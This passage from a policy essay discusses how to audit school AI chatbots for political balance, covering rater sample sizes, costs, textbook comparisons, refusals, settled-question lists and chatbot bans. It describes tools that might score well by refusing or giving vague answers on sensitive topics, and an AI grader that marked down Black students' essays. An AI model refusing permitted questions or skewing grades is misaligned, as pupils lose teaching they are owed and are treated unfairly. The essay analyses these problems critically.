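or about 14 points. The true gap could be 14 points in either direction, which most people would call unfair. More raters shrink the margin slowly, because it depends on the square root of their number.

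| Raters on each side | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
| 760 | 5 points |

Even with 760 raters on each side, the margin of error is five points. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap would need about 1,550 on each side. These calculations assume that the raters are a random sample of people with each view, which volunteers on a survey website aren't.

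The auditor can reduce the margin of error by averaging over questions. If each of the 200 raters reads one randomly chosen answer to each of the 40 open questions, there are 4,000 ratings on each side. One person's ratings will be correlated, because someone who distrusts computers will mark down all 40 answers. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the margin on the average gap is about 6.5 points, compared with about two points if all the ratings were independent.

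That is precise enough to detect a tool that generally favours one side, but not to show that the tool is fair on any particular subject. A tool that leans left on migration and right on tax could have an average gap of zero. If the auditor tested 40 questions separately at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look unfair by chance even if the tool were perfectly fair. The auditor should therefore retest any question that looks unfair with new raters before reporting bias.

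The 8,000 ratings would cost about £2,000 if each took a minute and raters were paid £15 an hour. With 760 people a side, the cost would rise to about £15,000. A single school couldn't justify that, but a national certification scheme easily could, and it would need to repeat the ratings whenever the supplier changed the model.

### Compared with a textbook and a teacher

A pass mark that no teaching material could reach would be useless. Textbooks leave out arguments, and teachers get tired, misremember statistics and have political opinions. So the auditor should also give the same raters textbook passages and teachers' answers to the same questions, without revealing which answers came from the tool. If 60% of one side and 45% of the other call the textbook fair, a tool with a true gap of eight points would be an improvement on the textbook's 15.

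In the 2007 court case behind England's guidance, Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, argued that the government had breached sections 406 and 407 by sending Al Gore's climate film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, to secondary schools. The judge found that the film promoted political views and contained errors, but that schools could still show it if teachers had notes that corrected the errors and pointed out where it was one-sided.

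Officials could write those notes because every class saw the same film, but they can't write notes for every chatbot conversation. A supplier could attach a general warning to every answer, but pupils would soon stop reading it. The balance therefore has to come from the answer itself or from a teacher who sees the conversation, which is a reason to expect more of each answer than of each textbook page.

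Matching the average teacher is a sensible minimum for accuracy but perhaps too low a bar for balance, partly because of scale. One teacher's slant might reach 150 pupils a year, and a different teacher may correct it the next year, but a popular tool could repeat the same slant in every subject until a pupil leaves school. Matching people can also mean copying their unfairness. In another study Knox cites, an AI grader scored essays by Black students lower than essays by Asian students, a gap that human scoring already had.

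The comparison should also include whatever the pupil would otherwise use, which for many teenagers is a general chatbot on their own phone, unsupervised. A tool that is only slightly better may still be worth having, though the case for it is weaker if the class would otherwise have discussed the question together.

### Would the standard make chatbots evasive?

If a supplier can lose a contract over one bad answer about abortion but faces no penalty for useless ones, it will give useless answers. Pupils would get "this is a complex issue, ask a trusted adult" on every sensitive subject. Some existing rules could encourage this. The Department for Education wants products to avoid prompting conversations about emotionally sensitive topics, and a cautious supplier could read that as a reason to block all discussion of abortion.

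The best way to keep a tool from scoring well by refusing questions is to count each unnecessary refusal as a failure. A tool that refuses 30% of the open questions and answers the rest perfectly would score 100% if the auditor graded only its answers, but 70% if refusals counted as failures. The limit on refusals in China's rules works this way, although the government there also decides which questions a model should refuse.

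Vague answers are harder to count than refusals. An auditor could require that a reply on an open question include at least two real arguments for each main view, and then ask some pupils to explain what each side believes and why. If they can't, the answer has failed as teaching, even if everyone found it fair. A few refusals will still be right. For example, a pupil who asks about abortion because she is pregnant needs to talk to a person quickly rather than read a balanced essay.

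### Would it freeze today's opinions?

A standard needs a list of settled questions, and the people who write it will mostly share the views of educated people in their own time. Such people once supported compulsory sterilisation. A mistake like that in a textbook misled only the book's readers, but in a national standard it would be repeated in every certified tool, and suppliers would have no reason to show pupils dissenting views. This seems the most serious objection to the standard.

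To reduce the danger, every entry on the settled list should give its reason and a review date, anyone should be able to challenge it, and a moral claim should need a stronger case than a factual one. The tool should also explain the best-known objections to an entry when a pupil asks. The list can be short, because the standard only needs to classify enough questions to test whether the tool handles each type properly.

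Who chooses the audit questions matters more than how many there are. England's certification scheme will be government-run, and if it becomes compulsory, a clause on political balance would give ministers some power over what chatbots tell pupils about them. It would be safer for the government to require an audit with public results, and to let a body that ministers can't dismiss choose the questions. That body could still be wrong, or its members could all share the same views, but teachers, parents and researchers could at least read its reasons and run their own tests.

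### Should pupils have a chatbot at all?

On 17 November 2026, the English education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He was answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and possible harm to pupils. Two weeks earlier, he had talked about a code of practice for education technology, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

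It isn't obvious how this fits with his own department's standards, which cover chatbots and personal tutors. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the education secretary also argued that AI should expand opportunity for every child, provided it is safe. Perhaps Waugh meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not tools built for schools. If he meant both, a large part of the certification scheme would have no products to certify.

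Others have gone beyond statements. In September, New York City stopped pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI for a year, and Los Angeles blocked it for students of all ages on district devices. The case for keeping chatbots out of school might go:

1. Pupils learn to reason by doing difficult thinking themselves.
2. A chatbot makes it very easy to avoid that.
3. Schools let smartphones in before anyone understood the harm, and it took them many years to reverse the decision.
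4. So schools should keep chatbots out until someone shows that they do more good than harm.

Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exams regulator, has made a similar argument. He called "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential and pointed to the damage from unlimited smartphone access, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). But he warned against "undiscriminating" use, which leaves room for some use.

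The case against using a chatbot is stronger for open questions than for maths practice. In a class discussion about immigration, a pupil has to listen to someone who disagrees, work out a reply and perhaps apologise afterwards. A pupil who asks a chatbot gets a tidy list of arguments, and no clause in a standard can make up for the missing discussion. There is still little research showing that chatbots help pupils learn, so the burden of proof in the conclusion seems fair.

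The second premise depends on the tool's design. A tool that asks what the pupil thinks before it offers anything, as the department expects in its standards, is harder to use as a shortcut, though a determined 14-year-old will still manage it. The comparison with smartphones is also imperfect, because a school can quickly switch off its own chatbot and pupils don't carry it in their pockets.

A school chatbot lets teachers see the conversations and set the rules, which they can't do with a pupil's own phone. This is a better argument against a ban than the usual one, that pupils will use chatbots anyway, which is true but doesn't show that schools should supply them. But a chatbot supplied by the school also carries the school's authority, so a pupil may trust its answer on abortion more than an answer from a random app.

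A district can ban chatbots temporarily while it tests them against a standard. Knox writes that New York and Los Angeles "banned what they could not test", and that a ban gives a district time but doesn't identify which tools are safe. New York plans to use the year of its ban to review every technology tool in its schools. Keeping chatbots out until one meets the standard seems a reasonable default, especially in primary schools, where pupils are least able to question an answer. It's harder to defend for 17-year-olds who will soon be voting and have probably used chatbots for years.

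Banning pupils from using language models wouldn't remove the models from lessons, because teachers also use them to write worksheets. A school with such a ban would still need someone to check whether a worksheet on immigration, for example, gives both sides.
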